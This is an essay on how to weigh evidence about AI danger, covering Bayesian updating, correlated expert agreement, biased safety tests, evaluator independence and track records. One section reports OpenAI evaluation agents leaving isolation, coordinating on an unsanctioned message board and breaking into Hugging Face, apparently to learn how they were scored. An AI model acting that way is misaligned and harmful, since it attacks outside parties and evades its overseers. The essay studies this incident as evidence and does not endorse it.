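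Let *p* be how likely you thought something was before an ordinary instrument reported it, and *r* the chance that the instrument reports correctly. Your new probability should be *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)). If the instrument is no better than a coin toss, *r* is one half and the formula gives *p*, the probability you started with. So someone who learns that a source is worthless should return to what they thought without it, and should not conclude that the source was wrong. If a critic shows that your fear of AI came from films, you should go back to what you thought without them, and you might still be quite worried if you had other reasons.

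It is harder to treat your own reasoning as an instrument. Before take-off, the pilot would have said that the state of her brain had nothing to do with how much fuel a given gauge reading indicates. On the standard mathematics, she should therefore ignore ground control. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that she cannot coherently solve this problem by treating her reasoning as a gauge if she has become unsure what it is rational to believe. A real pilot should still look for somewhere to refuel, even though the philosophical problem is unsolved. The problem matters less for someone weighing other people's reports about AI, because those reports can be treated much more like gauges.

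Some doubts are too weak to require giving up a belief but too strong to ignore. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give people a practical reason to address the doubt while keeping the belief. For example, the student from the reading group might spend a month reading the best critics of *Superintelligence*.

### Ten people who agree

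How much you should update when ten experts endorse a claim depends on how they came to agree. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the ten experts reach their views independently, the odds double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. A claim that started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends up at about 91%.

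If nine of the ten are repeating what the tenth told them, the odds double only once, and the claim's probability rises from 1% to about 2%. If a funder chose all ten because they already agreed, and could have found ten such people whether or not the claim was true, their endorsements leave the probability at 1%. Ten supporters among the first dozen experts the funder considered would be much stronger evidence than ten picked from several thousand.

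These are extreme cases, and the people who worry about AI fall somewhere between them. Many read the same few books, and some got grants from people who had also read them. A list of a thousand signatures is therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. But people who share a source don't always simply repeat it. If ten mathematicians each check the same proof for mistakes, their agreement is much stronger evidence than one person's approval, because any of them might have found an error. Similarly, the agreement of someone who tried hard to refute Bostrom's argument and failed should count for more than that of someone who found it exciting.

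### Tests that would report danger anyway

The same reasoning applies to experiments. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous AI systems and 4.5% of safe ones. A dangerous system is then 20 times as likely to be flagged as a safe one. This number is the likelihood ratio, and when a system is flagged, you multiply your odds that it is dangerous by it. Someone who thought the system had a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that to 69%, and someone who started at 50% should go to 95%.

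Now suppose that any system would fail half of these tests, perhaps because the testers told it to reach a goal no matter what and left it only forbidden ways to do so. You can't tell which tests those are. A dangerous system now fails 95% of the time and a safe one about 52% of the time, so the ratio of the two rates drops from 20 to about 1.8.

| Share of tests that would report danger regardless | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
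|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 69% | 95% |
| One in ten | about 6.5 | 42% | 87% |
| Half | about 1.8 | 17% | 65% |

Even a few bad tests can greatly weaken the evidence. If half the tests are bad, a safe system will fail at least half the time, so the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the other tests are. But this happens because the reader doesn't know which tests are bad. A reader who can see how a test worked, or who learns that a harmless system passed it, can discard the bad tests and restore the ratio to 20.

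Transformer quotes critics who compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They worry that a small, tightly knit group of researchers who already expect AI to go rogue will read too much into what it does. In the best-known ape project, the psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences in sign language. When he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was mostly copying his teachers, and he published this finding in 1979. His conclusion was easier to trust because he had hoped for the opposite result.

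### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its August *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

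METR is less independent than an outsider would be. According to Transformer, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former employees of Coefficient Giving and other organizations linked to effective altruism. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Ties to the companies might make an evaluator lenient, ties to worried donors might make it alarmist, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

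How much this matters depends on the claim. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", so hardly anything about it depends on METR's word, and METR's funding is very unlikely to have led to a false report. The numbers depend more on METR's work, and the motive depends on it most, because somebody had to interpret what the agents wrote and did. A second investigator with different connections would be most useful for checking the motive. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, gets its money from the government, although its staff may well have read the same books.

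The break-in is strong evidence that large numbers of agents like these will sometimes break rules, and that OpenAI had not contained them. It is much weaker evidence that AI will one day cause human extinction, because many people who think extinction unlikely would also expect badly supervised agents to cause trouble. If, for illustration, the break-in was one and a half times as likely in a world heading for human extinction as in one that is not, someone who started at 10% should go to about 14%. Someone who went from 10% to 69% would have to explain why it was about 20 times as likely.

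### Sceptics and companies

We should also ask whether a sceptic would have said the same thing if AI were dangerous. Some academics kept away from alignment research because the people in it seemed like missionaries. That reaction to the people is understandable, but it would have been the same whether or not AI was dangerous. Academics who dismissed the subject because their colleagues did are like the nine experts who repeated what the tenth said. And if a critic's account of the field's eugenic roots would read the same had no AI agent ever broken into anything, it isn't evidence about the agents.

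Sceptics can fail the test more subtly by explaining away every result. They say a system is harmless if it behaves well, and that somebody prompted it if it behaves badly. The second explanation is sometimes correct, and repeating the evaluation without the prompt would show whether it is. Sceptics are worth listening to if they will say in advance what result would worry them.

Companies have more control over what the public sees. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said this scrutiny affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. If this is right, ten reassuring papers from a company may be weak evidence,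 since nobody outside knows how many others it discouraged or held back. An alarming paper is stronger evidence because it was published despite that scrutiny.

Kayser-Bril and others think that talk of catastrophe helps AI companies, and Transformer makes a similar complaint about "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of terrible risks and present themselves as the people to trust with them. So not everything a company says about danger counts as a confession. An executive who says AI might end the world has admitted nothing a customer could sue over, and may have impressed an investor. But a company that says its own agents broke into another firm's computers on a particular date invites lawsuits, and would have little reason to say so if it weren't true.

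Transformer also deserves some credit by this standard, because it published a long article about the insularity of a field that its main funder pays for.

### Track records

A good record of predictions is some of the best evidence that a person's beliefs are connected with the truth, wherever those beliefs came from. People who worried about AI in 2015 generally thought that it might improve very quickly. Most of their critics wrongly thought this was far-fetched. So it is reasonable to trust the worriers more, and several people who once dismissed them now do.

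But the record looks different over a longer period. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such claims absurd. He lost to a chess program in 1967, but for decades he looked right, and somebody who compared the records in 1990 would have trusted the sceptics.

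People also tend to remember odd groups that turned out to be right and forget the many that didn't. A fair assessment therefore has to include the misses. For example, nearly everyone who wrote about dangerous AI around 2000 failed to foresee machines that learn from human writing.

People who were right about the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about the danger, just as an engineer who correctly predicts that a river will rise may be wrong about whether the dam will hold. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but people do have records on smaller questions, such as whether AI agents would try to get round the rules of a test. Those records are more relevant to the danger than predictions about how soon a computer would pass an exam.

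### What an idea does

Srinivasan thinks a genealogist can ask about more than whether an idea is true. She reads Nietzsche and Foucault as more interested in what ideas do: which practices they support, what sort of people they help to form and whose power they strengthen. Her example from recent history is Samuel Moyn's work on human rights. Moyn argues that the language of human rights became popular in the 1970s and has since helped to justify Western interventions, while drawing attention away from inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that this blames human rights for what people have done in their name, and that one might as well blame justice or love. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is saying the idea succeeded partly because it was useful to powerful people, which is different from blaming the idea.

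This claim needs its own evidence, because the fact that an idea benefits somebody doesn't show that it spread for that reason. Umbrellas benefit the people who sell them, for example, but they spread because of rain. Srinivasan recognizes that if nobody introduced an idea for the sake of its effects, something else must have selected it for those effects, and she says that identifying what this could be in a society is complicated.

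Evidence that an idea served some interest can matter a great deal without affecting whether the idea is true. In 1900 the San Francisco authorities found plague in Chinatown and quarantined the district. They drew the boundary to exclude buildings owned by white people, and a federal court soon ended the quarantine as discriminatory. The idea that there was plague in the city had served racial prejudice, but it was true, so the right response was to change the quarantine and keep the belief. The plague killed more than a hundred people over the next few years, while the governor of California, worried about trade, denied that it existed.

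We can also ask Srinivasan's question about the fear of AI. The fear has helped to recruit safety researchers and to start some of the companies they worry about, and it has given those companies a reason to say that only they can be trusted. These effects bear on what governments should do. For example, a minister can believe that AI is dangerous and still refuse to let the companies write the rules.

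Sometimes, though, an idea affects the evidence for it. Fear of AI has brought money to people who look for dangerous behaviour, so there are more reports of such behaviour than there would otherwise have been. Some of these people have found real problems that nobody else was looking for. To judge whether the danger has grown as fast as the number of reports, a reader would also need to know how many tests found nothing.
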